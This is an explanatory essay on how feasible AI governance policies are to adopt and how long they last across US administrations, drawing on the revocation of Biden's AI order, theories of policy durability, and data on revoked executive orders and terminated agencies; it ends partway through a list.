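# Political feasibility and durability of AI governance policies across changing administrations

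## What it means for an AI policy to be feasible and to last

AI governance policies are the laws, orders, rules and agreements through which governments try to steer how companies build and use AI. A policy meant to reduce the risks of AI has to win approval and then survive elections. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, won approval but did not survive the next presidential election. An executive order is a US president's written direction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. According to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), Biden's order required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, or public health and safety to share their safety-test results with the government before release. Donald Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. The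 White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 entries.

Trump had promised this during the campaign. In mid-2024, Brookings, a Washington think tank, had explained why the policy was so vulnerable. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, although its members had introduced 298 AI-related bills since 2017, 183 of them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The White House had instead relied on its own powers, which the next administration could use to reverse the policy.

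### Political feasibility

Political feasibility is the chance that the people whose consent a policy needs will adopt it within a stated time. In *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, Dror (1969) similarly treated the feasibility of each policy alternative as a probability that changes over time and that an analyst can estimate by polling experts in repeated rounds.

Many philosophers dislike this definition. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, discusses the philosopher David Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss. It is easy to do, but you will almost certainly never do it, so it would be infeasible under a definition based only on probability, which sounds wrong. Estlund prefers to ask whether someone would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. That question is better for assigning blame, because it stops a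 legislator from claiming that a bill was infeasible when it lacked only that legislator's vote. Carey replies that judgments of feasibility do several jobs, including prediction. Someone deciding which AI bill to work on for the next two years needs to predict whether the Senate will pass it, not whether the Senate could.

A probability also has to refer to a specific event. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, analyze feasibility as a relation between particular agents, actions and historical contexts. Jewell and Cherp, in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, turn that into three questions: feasibility of what, when and where, and for whom? A federal bill that requires licenses for the largest training runs has some probability of passing Congress before January 2029, even if nobody knows it well, but "AI licensing" is too vague to have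 one. Jewell and Cherp also warn, in a point that applies to AI policy too, that analysts who look mainly at benefits and motives mistake desirability for feasibility. Analysts should look at the burden on the people who must act, and whether those people can bear it.

Skodvin (2007), in *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*, points out that the groups a policy regulates have no vote on it. They matter only if they can influence decision-makers who can swing the outcome, so feasibility depends on whether a winning coalition can form in the body that decides. In one of her examples, Norway's carbon tax, economic weight alone was not enough to secure an exemption. Energy-intensive industry on the mainland won one, while the offshore petroleum sector, which contributed much more to the economy, paid a rising tax through the 1990s.

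Some definitions of feasibility, including one that Skodvin quotes from the political scientist David Webber, also include whether the policy solves the problem. It is better to treat effectiveness separately, because a useless policy can be very feasible.

### Durability, and how policies end

A policy's durability is how long it stays in force and officials keep applying it, including under governments that did not choose it. *The Quest for Durability* (Jordan and Moore, 2020) defines a durable policy as one that endures and has influence over a particularly long period. It notes that there is no accepted minimum, though scholars often settle for one electoral cycle. The 2023 order lasted just under fifteen months, which is shorter than one cycle.

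Years in force are an imperfect measure, though, because a policy can finish its work before it is revoked. Much of Biden's AI order consisted of one-off assignments to agencies, such as studies of AI's effects on cybersecurity, education and work. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the agencies had written their reports and that the order's work was complete whether or not anyone rescinded it. But the order also imposed standing duties, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements for developers. Most proposals to reduce AI risk are standing duties, so how long they stay in force matters.

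Formal repeal is the most visible way for a policy to end. A president revokes an order, an agency rescinds a rule, or a legislature repeals a statute. But repeal may not undo everything officials built on the policy. When Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order, he left the agencies' earlier actions standing for the moment and told the heads of two White House councils to review them and "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate." New presidents also leave some policies in place. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, noted that Trump did not touch Biden's January 2025 order on energy for AI data centers, perhaps because he wanted the industry to grow.

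A policy can also lose its funding or staff. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025) describes how a determined president can use budget and personnel moves to weaken an agency until it can no longer do the job Congress gave it, even though the statute remains in force. AI policy looks especially vulnerable to this because testing the most capable models requires specialists whom private companies also want to hire.

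Officials can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced AI chips according to the buyer's country. That May, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls announced that it was rescinding the rule and would issue a formal regulation later (BIS, 2025). The law firm Reed Smith (2025) reported that the responsible under secretary had told the bureau not to enforce the rule in the meantime. About a year later the bureau had still not formally repealed it, and another law firm, Pillsbury, was warning clients that the rule remained in effect and that the time limit for bringing export cases is five years. A company that relied on the announcement would have a defense, but the next administration could still bring a case over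 a mid-2026 shipment until mid-2031.

### Who can undo what

How a policy can end depends heavily on its legal form. The table lists the main forms in the United States, with federal ones ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to adopt, followed by state laws and international agreements.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Any company that signed, at any time |
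| Executive order | The president alone | A later president, by signing another order; Congress, by statute; a court, if the order exceeds the president's powers |
| Agency guidance | An agency or the White House budget office | The same office under new leadership, usually with little procedure |
| Agency rule | An agency using powers from a statute, usually after public comment | The agency, usually through another round of rulemaking; Congress and the president together, on a fast track, soon after the rule appears; a court |
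| Federal statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president | Congress and the president, by passing another statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |
| State law | A state's legislature and governor | The same state; Congress, by overriding it; a court |
| International agreement | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty | In practice, usually the president alone; other countries, by leaving |

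The Biden administration used several of these at once. Brookings lists the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made in July 2023, the executive order that October, and a budget-office memorandum that bound federal agencies. A policy can also move down the table. In his first term, Trump created the American AI Initiative, a program to promote AI development, by executive order. Congress later wrote it into law, so a president could no longer end it by executive order.

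Statutes are rare because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. A party seldom holds 60 seats, so a bill usually needs votes from the other party. The same rule protects a law once it passes, because repeal needs 60 votes too. Its funding is less protected. Congress can change taxes and some spending by simple majority through a special budget procedure, and the annual funding of most offices lapses unless Congress renews it. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal an AI law might therefore still deprive it of funding.

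The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A president can therefore block nearly any new AI statute, or nearly any repeal of an existing one, while in office.

Federal law can also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. A federal "floor" sets a minimum standard and allows stricter state laws, while a "ceiling" forbids them. The choice affects durability as well as strictness, because if Congress removes most of the federal law's requirements but keeps the ceiling, states cannot replace them with their own.

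Some laws have a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause can make a law more likely to pass, because legislators who doubt a policy may accept it temporarily. It also shifts the burden of finding 60 votes in the U.S. Senate from opponents who want to repeal the law to supporters who want to renew it.

### The main policies, from cheap to costly

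Most of these policies apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually define these developers by the computing power they use and their annual revenue. The policies below are ordered roughly from least to most costly for developers.

Transparency rules require developers to publish how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. Many large developers already write such documents, so the extra cost is small. Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, within a set time. Whistleblower protections bar companies from punishing employees who report dangers, and cost a company very little until an employee has something to report.

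In an audit, an outside firm checks whether a developer does what it has promised, which requires fees, staff time and access to trade secrets. In government testing, officials do the checking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, does this in the United States. Testing is a small burden on the developer if it is voluntary or follows release, but a much larger one if a launch has to wait for the result.

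Chip export controls forbid the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries or companies without government permission. They are hard to place in a ranking of policies by cost to developers, because chipmakers lose the sales and American developers may even gain when rivals are short of chips. This may help explain why, as Brookings observed, the controls began under Trump and accelerated under Biden.

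Emergency shutdown powers let the government order a developer to stop training or running a model. They impose no burden in most years but could impose an enormous one in a year when the government uses them. Licensing bars developers from training or releasing a covered model without government permission, so it creates delay and uncertainty for every covered model, dangerous or not. A pause or ban stops all training of models above some threshold, either temporarily or indefinitely.

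The ranking is a judgment, and details can change it. A strict audit law, for example, might cost developers more than a lenient license. But cost to developers is a reasonable first guide to feasibility. Skodvin draws on an argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that a small group facing a large cost will organize against a policy, while the many people who would each gain a little mostly won't organize for it. Buchanan and Tullock suggested compensating the losers. Germany did this when it committed more than €40 billion to communities that would suffer from its exit from coal, as Jewell and Cherp recount.

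### Why one number is not enough

Policies that are easy to adopt tend to be easy to undo, so ranking them by feasibility or durability alone leads to bad advice. A rough way to combine the two is to calculate a policy's expected years in force, which is its chance of adoption multiplied by the average number of years it would stay in force once adopted. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

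Take a ten-year period and a proposed statute with a 20% chance of passing. Suppose its hazard rate, meaning the chance that a policy still in force at the start of a year ends during that year, is 2%. After one year 98% of such statutes would remain, after two years 96%, and after ten years about 82%. Adding up the years gives about 9 of the possible 10, so the statute is worth

20% × 9 = 1.8 expected years.

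Now take an executive order with an 80% chance of being signed. The presidency changes hands after two years, and the new president revokes the order with a probability of 50%. If it gets past that point it lasts the remaining eight years. The order is worth

80% × (2 + 50% × 8) = 4.8 expected years.

So the statute has to do about 2.7 times as much good per year to be the better bet. This is plausible because an order can use only the powers that the Constitution or existing statutes give the president, while a new statute can create duties, fines and funding that no order could.

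The comparison depends mostly on two of the invented numbers, the statute's chance of passing and the chance that the next president revokes the order. Making the statute permanent would barely help, because a 20% chance of ten years in force is still only 2 expected years. The statute would need a little over a 50% chance of passing to match the order's expected years. If revocation were certain, the order would be worth 1.6 years, slightly less than the statute.

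The length of the period matters too. Over thirty years, with a new president every four years after the first change and a 50% chance of revocation each time, the order is still worth about 4.8 years, while the statute rises to about 4.5. Someone who expects the worst dangers from AI within a few years should lean toward the order, or toward the statute if they expect those dangers to last for decades.

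The calculation also assumes that the order and the statute are independent, which they may not be. The order might reduce support for the statute by making legislators feel that the problem has been dealt with, which is called crowding out. Or it might build experience and allies that make the statute easier to pass, which is called sequencing. In the toy example, if the order cut the statute's chance of passing from 20% to 10%, the expected years of statute would fall by 0.9. Because each of those years does 2.7 times as much good, this loss would cancel half the value of the order.

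## Theories of why policies outlast governments

Political scientists have several explanations for why some policies survive a change of power and others don't. The explanations overlap, but they have different implications for how to draft an AI policy, and each has a serious weakness.

### Coalition theory

Coalition theory holds that a policy is at risk when the people in power differ from those who enacted it. A president signs an order, or a coalition in Congress passes a law, because they prefer it to what came before, but they can't make their successors share that preference. Elections and retirements gradually replace them, and once the officials with the power to repeal the policy prefer what it replaced, they are likely to repeal it.

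The way a policy passes also affects whether it lasts. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer 2013) argues that a narrow margin is both a sign that a policy is vulnerable and a cause of that vulnerability. If nearly half of the legislature voted no, losing a few seats can put the policy's supporters in the minority. If the opposition party voted no as a bloc, it is already organized to keep fighting the policy and often has a reason to. Companies and agencies that expect a reversal may then put off the changes that would make the policy work.

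For AI, coalition theory predicts that rules with support in both parties will last and that rules one party adopts alone will last only until the other party wins the White House. The quick revocation of Biden's AI order and the growth of chip export controls under presidents of both parties fit this prediction.

The theory's main weakness is that party is a crude guide to what officials want. Patashnik and Zelizer's example is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which aimed to make the tax system simpler and more neutral. After George H. W. Bush was elected president in 1988, he pushed for new corporate tax breaks that undermined the act, even though the White House had stayed in Republican hands and he had been vice president when the act passed. Party may be an even worse guide for AI, because politicians have had less time to settle their views on it than on taxes.

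### Policy feedback

Coalition theory also takes politicians' preferences as given, but a policy can change what politicians have an interest in supporting, an effect called policy feedback. Patashnik and Zelizer, building on a 1993 essay by the political scientist Paul Pierson, describe roughly this process. A policy gives some people money, rights or a market. Those people make plans, hire staff or buy equipment that would lose value if the policy ended, so they organize to protect it, and a politician who wants to repeal it has to fight them. Congress created Medicare, the health program for older Americans, in 1965, and it was running within a year. Its beneficiaries have protected it ever since.

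Regulated companies can also come to defend a policy. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The power industry fought the rule in court but complied with it. By July 2018 the industry wanted the agency to keep the rule largely intact, according to *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule* (Reilly, 2018). *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (Bloomberg Law, 2018) reported that American Electric Power, Duke Energy and others said they wanted to keep the rule because they could not recoup what they had spent. In a letter that later entered the record of a 2020 congressional hearing, the Edison Electric Institute, other utility groups and two unions asked the EPA to finish its review of the rule and recognize "the capital investments already made for compliance."

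They got part of what they wanted. In February 2020, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the agency was about to withdraw its finding that the limits were "appropriate and necessary" but leave the limits in place. Coal executives had lobbied for the withdrawal.

The utilities were defending their past spending rather than the goal of cleaner air. After the Biden administration tightened the limits, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, which had signed the letter, published a fact sheet called *EPA's Unnecessary and Costly Mercury and Air Rule* (2025). In July 2025 the second Trump administration was planning to repeal the tighter limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advocates Decry Planned Mercury Rule Cutdown in Public Hearing* (2025). If AI companies behave similarly, those that have paid to comply with a rule may help keep it but oppose a stricter one.

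### Who would defend an AI audit rule?

In July 2026, for example, the governor of Illinois signed a law that will require large frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), this duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

Auditors are the obvious defenders of the law. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that firms paid to provide a service under a policy may protect it, even when members of the public each gain too little to organize. But few AI companies have $500 million in revenue, so auditors will have few clients and perhaps little lobbying power. They also won't earn anything from the audit requirement until it takes effect. If Congress overrode the law in 2027, auditors would probably put up little resistance.

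Auditors might also defend a weak version of the rule. An audit firm chosen and paid by the company it audits has reason to want audits to be compulsory but lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on how outsiders should assess leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of this "auditee pays" model and the alternatives to it.

Companies that have already complied would have weaker reasons to defend the rule than the utilities had. A power plant buys pollution controls once, whereas an audit costs money every year, so repeal would still save companies money. But they could lose a uniform standard. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical laws apart from the audit, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard. A company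 that has organized its work around one set of rules might resist switching to an unknown one.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill before they had spent anything on complying with it, so feedback can't explain their support. They might have supported it because the audit is modest. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. Companies also sometimes accept a mild rule in the hope of avoiding a harsher one. Trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, partly because certified auditors did not yet exist.

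State officials are likely to be more dependable defenders against a federal override, because it would take away powers they already hold, but they do not protect against a change of mind within Illinois.

The strongest objection to feedback theory is that policies don't generate their own political support very often, as the political scientists Galvin and Thurston argue. The classic studies mostly looked at successes such as Social Security, so they could show that feedback is possible but not how common it is. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* followed a panel of Americans through the early years of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and found that political factors competed with people's experience of the law in shaping their responses to it. Its theory is that partisanship and distrust of government can cancel out feedback, and that both a policy's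 benefits and its burdens produce feedback.

The burdens a policy imposes can get it repealed quickly. In 1988 Congress voted by a large margin to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, and charged the richest beneficiaries up to $800 a year extra to help pay for it. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. AI safety rules face the same problem, because their costs appear on a company's books while their main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, so nobody knows that the rules saved them personally.

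Policies can last longer when their benefits arrive early and are concentrated on few recipients. Social Security's payroll tax began in 1937, but its pensions were not due until 1942. Congress noticed that the program was losing popularity and moved the first payments forward to 1940. Patashnik and Zelizer contrast such adjustments with the Model Cities program of the 1960s, whose designers wanted to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total budget. No district received enough for people there to care about, and the program was absorbed into another funding stream within a few years. An AI office that gives a small grant to every state might end the same way.

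### Outcome immutability

According to the theory of outcome immutability, some policies survive because revoking them would change little. The theory distinguishes a policy, such as an order to sell a piece of public land, from its outcome, which is that someone else now owns the land. A new president who revokes the order makes a symbolic gain, because supporters like to see a rival's work struck down. Revoking a policy may also change its outcome, but only if that outcome is still reversible.

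An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose revoking an order brings a symbolic gain of 2, plus up to 10 from changed outcomes, and costs 5 in staff time, legal work and political attention. The president's gain is then

2 + 10 × (the share of the outcomes that revocation can still change).

If the outcomes are fully reversible, the gain from revoking the order is 12. This exceeds the loss of 5, so the president revokes it. If only a fifth of the outcomes are reversible, the gain is 4 and the order stays, even if the president dislikes it just as much. The break-even point is 30% of outcomes being reversible.

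Immutability differs from policy feedback, although the two often occur together. Suppose a president opens part of the seabed to drilling. Oil companies that have built rigs will lobby against a reversal, which is feedback. Even if they fail, nobody can put back the oil they have already extracted, which is immutability.

Some policies last because their effects can't be undone, which mostly works against AI safety. A duty to test models before release no longer protects anyone from new models once a president cancels it. Decisions that spread AI are often harder to reverse. An administration can ban chip exports, but it can't bring back the chips that its predecessor let companies sell. Nor can it recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once a developer has published them. A permissive administration can therefore have more lasting effects than a strict one.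 Some safety measures also have lasting results, such as publishing test methods or training specialists, but they don't bind developers.

The theory is weaker at predicting which orders presidents will formally revoke. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered local police to return certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers. Within six months the agencies had given it up, and the government destroyed much of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017 anyway, but this had no practical effect on how much equipment the police had. He resembles the president in the example above whose symbolic gain is 6, and who will revoke the order even if none of its effects can be undone.

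The effort needed to revoke an order also varies. Trump revoked Biden's AI order as one entry on a long list, which took little extra effort. If the effort in the example falls from 5 to 1, the president revokes the mostly irreversible order as well.

### How an order can strengthen its own supporters

*Persistent unilateral action* (Foster, 2024) attributes the fragility of executive orders, compared with statutes, to the strength of the interest groups behind them. Most people assume the difference comes from legal form. Strong groups can get statutes and are still strong when the time comes to defend them, while weak groups have to settle for orders. These groups are often still too weak to protect their orders later, although an order can sometimes make a weak group strong. Orders would therefore be reversed more often than statutes even if both were equally easy to reverse.

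Foster's model has two periods. In the first, the president sympathizes with a group that wants a policy change, but Congress does not. In the second, a new president and Congress both oppose the group. A rival group works against it throughout. The main assumptions are:

- An order can move policy only a limited distance, because a president's legal discretion is limited. A statute can move it any distance.
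- Both groups spend their whole budgets on influence, and politicians shift toward the group that spends more.
- A group's budget grows when policy moves its way and shrinks when policy moves the other way. Foster calls the strength of this effect β.
- Everyone is short-sighted and considers only the current period. Foster shows that the main results largely hold without this assumption.

Policies in the model can be placed on a line, where the existing policy is at 0 and negative numbers give the group more of what it wants. Foster starts Congress at 1, limits an order to −0.5, and gives the rival a budget of 2. If the group also has a budget of 2, the two budgets cancel out, Congress stays at 1 and passes nothing, and the president signs an order that moves policy to −0.5.

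The order now changes the budgets. Under the simple version of the effect in Foster's illustration, the group's budget rises to 2 + 0.5β and the rival's falls to 2 − 0.5β. The new government also starts at 1, and the groups' spending pulls it to

1 + (2 − 0.5β) − (2 + 0.5β) = 1 − β.

If β is 0, the new government moves policy to 1, as it would have done without the order. If β is 1, policy returns to 0. The order persists in Foster's sense, which means that policy moves even further in the group's favor, only if β is above 1.5. A group with a starting budget of 4 would not have needed the order. It would have pulled Congress to −1 and won a statute in the first period, and the same strength would have protected the statute in the second.

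Foster's main example is cannabis. Federal law banned it, but Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors in memos to leave businesses mostly alone in states that had legalized the drug. A legal industry grew in those states, paid taxes and hired lobbyists. In January 2018 Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, rescinded the memos. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favored legalization in 2012, responded by blocking about 20 Justice Department nominations for three months, until he got a promise that the department would leave his state's industry alone. Two years after Sessions rescinded the memos, there was no clear sign that federal enforcement had resumed.

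The effect fails when β is small, meaning that the policy does little to shift the balance between the groups. Since the 1980s, Republican presidents have barred foreign organizations that provide or promote abortion from receiving US funds, and Democratic presidents have lifted the bar, because neither version of the policy shifts that balance enough to prevent the next reversal. The effect also fails when the group starts out so weak that even strong feedback can't save it, or when the order provokes a backlash that helps the other side.

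Biden's AI order looks like a case of small β. Its requirement to report safety tests to the government gave no industry a new source of income. By contrast, an order requiring federal agencies to buy only independently audited models would have brought auditors new clients. This explanation is only a guess, though, because coalition theory also predicts the order's revocation.

The main objection to the model is that nobody knows how to measure β before a policy takes effect. If analysts infer it from whether the policy survived, the explanation becomes circular. The model also leaves out growth unrelated to policy, which is a large omission for AI. If the rival is a coalition of AI developers, and its budget grows by 1 between the two periods because business is good, β has to exceed 2.5 instead of 1.5.

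### Designing for an unfriendly successor

If a policy's supporters can't count on allies in office or a strong lobby, they can try to write rules that still work when officials are hostile. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* applies the engineering idea of graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working in some form after a part breaks, as when an airplane lands with a dead engine. In AI policy, the part most likely to break is the executive branch, which both the Biden and Trump administrations have relied on heavily.

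The essay's first example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting an AI danger would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court. Hostile officials could therefore delay a case for about six months, but not indefinitely. They could still issue a badly reasoned rejection before the deadline, as the essay concedes, but it would be on the record.

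The Illinois audit law has a weak point by this standard because only the attorney general can enforce it. An attorney general who dislikes the law could leave it unenforced for a whole term.

The other example is technical expertise inside Congress, so that legislators can judge claims about AI without depending on lobbyists or the administration. Congress had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until 1995. The essay argues for reviving it or building a modern replacement, and more generally for writing this kind of capacity into law. But Congress ended the office by defunding it, so a hostile majority in Congress could still eliminate expertise that is out of the president's reach. The essay estimates that a more ambitious proposal, a federally funded network of experts to help state attorneys general, would probably need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic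 chamber.

The essay acknowledges that spreading authority around can also slow down a future administration that is trying to enact good policy quickly. This matters a lot for anyone who thinks AI could become dangerous faster than courts and committees usually move. The essay concludes that it is still safer at this stage to err toward decentralizing. That is reasonable for whistleblower cases, where a six-month delay is tolerable, but much less so for an emergency order to shut down a model.

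Political scientists use the term "deck stacking" for writing procedures that will favor your side after you leave office. Patashnik and Zelizer question whether it works reliably, because the losing side usually helps write the law and adds procedures of its own. Later officials can also neutralize a design that looked secure when the law passed.

Procedures that outlast a government can help a later one abuse its power. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models governments that use AI to make administrative decisions and standardize their reviews so that the decisions are easy to check. This also makes it easier for a later government to learn what will pass review and to abuse its power while appearing to follow the law. Such systems may also be hard to unwind because agencies come to depend on them.

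### The case against durability

A durable policy can also be a bad one, and this is a serious worry for AI because the technology changes so quickly. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As computing gets cheaper, the law will apply to smaller companies whose models are far less capable than the leading ones. It may also miss a dangerous model that, thanks to better training methods, needed less computing power than the threshold. The auditors and compliance departments that are expected to defend a policy under feedback theory would have reason to defend this one even after it became outdated.

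The argument for sunset clauses is that legislators must reconsider a law in order to renew it, and a fixed date means they don't first have to agree on whether circumstances have changed. Sunsets can also protect a reform if they apply to the body most likely to undermine it. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had shielded airlines from competition. Deregulation remained in place after the board closed.

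An expiry date works as a review only if the legislature can conduct one. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that Congress's ability to reauthorize programs effectively will be highly limited unless it changes its internal structure. A good AI law could lapse because Congress didn't find time to renew it, or because 41 senators blocked its renewal. An expiry date also weakens policy feedback from the start, because few people would build an auditing business around a rule that may vanish in three years.

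A legislature can avoid some of this by making the duty permanent and letting an agency adjust the threshold that decides who is covered. But an agency under hostile leadership could then raise the threshold until the law covered nobody, so the legislature also has to limit how far the agency can move it.

US air pollution law works similarly. According to NRECA, the EPA must re-examine the remaining risks from power plants' toxic emissions every eight years and revise its limits if necessary. The old limits don't expire in the meantime. Eight years is far too long for AI, but an AI law could combine a permanent audit duty with a threshold that an agency must revisit every year or two.

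## How often executive orders, agencies and laws are undone

Presidents have formally revoked only about a quarter of the executive orders signed since 1937, even though a successor can cancel an order with a signature. That rate is a poor guide to what happens to a contested order today. Researchers have also counted how often the US government closes agencies and how long state policies last. None of these counts is about AI, but they give a starting point for guessing how long an AI policy will survive.

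### Executive orders since 1937

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used revocations between 1937 and 2013 to work out when presidents cancel executive orders. The paper used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. This method can include orders that were still in force when the data ended in 2013, even though nobody knew how much longer they would last. Leaving them out would make orders in general look short-lived, because only those that had already ended would remain. Researchers calculate each year's hazard rate, the share of orders still in force that are revoked that year, and compare it under different conditions, such as when the president belongs to a different party from the one who signed the order.

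In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected Thrower's data and extended them to 2021. Among other errors, the original data had the wrong revoking president for 65 orders. The new data cover about 6,500 orders and 1,600 revocations. Thrower's results changed little when Lowande and Poznansky fixed the errors, but a lot when they changed the control variables. Depending on the controls, a political factor could appear to raise the risk of revocation, lower it or have no clear effect. The finding that held up best was that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

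In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House said at the time that all of them were obsolete or inactive. Reagan got news coverage for setting a record and could present the move as deregulation, although hardly anything changed in practice. A survival model nevertheless counts each revocation as separate evidence about why presidents revoke orders, so anything that was true of 1986, such as the inflation rate or which party held the Senate, can look like a cause. Without these revocations, Thrower's main effects are weaker and the share of orders that presidents have revoked falls from about a quarter to about a fifth.

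Presidents also use the word "revoke" loosely. They sometimes write that a new order "supersedes" an old one, which can mean replacing it entirely or barely changing it. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on how presidents alter orders, half of the orders from 1949 to 2013 were eventually altered. Presidents revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted more than once. Fewer than 1% of the amendments were rewrites, so a count of revocations probably catches most of the large formal changes, but it misses orders that officials stopped applying.

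To avoid these problems, Lowande and Poznansky asked only whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. On average, the chance was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued when one party held both the White House and Congress, perhaps because presidents in that position compromise less. Even with both increases, the chance stays below 20%.

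The type of order mattered more. Some orders directly release, move or set aside government property or staff, which makes their effects hard to reverse. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of other orders. In the next term alone, the gap was 6.6 percentage points after controlling for political conditions. A change of party had no clear effect on whether hard-to-reverse orders were revoked, so its overall effect seems to come mostly from other orders. But the difference in this effect between the two groups is statistically uncertain.

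Most AI orders would count as easy to reverse, and presidents revoke such orders more often. Lowande and Poznansky classify an order this way if it sets up a task force, asks for recommendations or tells agencies to write regulations. These orders have become more common. Until the early 1950s most orders directly affected government property or staff, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has. The average revocation rate since 1937 therefore probably understates the risk to a modern order.

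### Revocations since 2017

In their first year in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's executive orders, Barack Obama revoked 9 of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's, according to *Between Two Fires*. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders*, an analysis from January 2017, found that the average number of reversals per year was only about a tenth higher after a change of party than after a handover within the same party. It suggested that the difference may be small because most orders are routine and administrative.

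Revocations have since risen sharply. Trump signed 220 orders in his first term, and by January 2025 he and Joe Biden had revoked 72 of them, or 33%. A few of these were orders Trump himself replaced, such as the first version of his 2017 travel ban. Within a year of returning to office, Trump revoked 104 of Biden's 162 orders, or 64%, according to The Washington Times (2026). That is nearly six times the historical average for a full term.

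Reagan revoked obsolete orders in batches, and presidents now revoke current ones the same way. After revoking a long list of orders in January 2025, Trump rescinded another 18 of Biden's executive actions on one Friday that March, The Washington Times reported. A batch can include orders too minor to attract a successor's attention on their own.

It is hard to know whether this will continue. Both recent figures involve Trump, once as the president whose orders a successor revoked and once as the successor. They could reflect a lasting change in how presidents treat each other's orders, or only the hostility between these two administrations.

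The next president will inherit an unusually large number of executive orders. By mid-December 2025, Trump had signed 221 in his second term, one more than in his whole first term, according to Pew Research Center (2025). States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026) counted 292 by October 22, 2026. The next president would revoke about 32 of those 292 at the historical rate of 11%, about 96 at the rate for Trump's first-term orders, and about 187 at the rate for Biden's.

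Biden's main statutes survived better than his executive orders. The Washington Times noted that his infrastructure law and the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for American chip manufacturing, were still intact a year into Trump's second term. But two well-known laws are too few to generalize from, and both send money to companies and communities that would object to losing it, an advantage an AI safety statute would not have.

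### Agencies and programs

The best-known evidence for the common claim that government agencies last forever undercounts how many are closed. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had been terminated. But he compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

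Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this by listing every agency created between 1946 and 1997 that was large enough to appear in the government's official manual, excluding purely advisory bodies. The government had terminated 251 of these 426 agencies by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62%, although 251 out of 426 is 59%. The data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so an agency's average chance of being terminated in a given year was just under 4%.

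Lewis then estimated how political conditions change that rate:

- A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began raised it by about 67%. An agency with a 3% risk each year under a friendly president would have a 5% risk under an unfriendly one.
- It was about twice as high when the same party held the White House and Congress. Under divided government, an agency's defenders are more likely to control one of the two.
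- A complete reversal, from one party controlling everything to the other party controlling everything, raised it by 236%, to more than three times its former level.
- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as agencies created by executive action.

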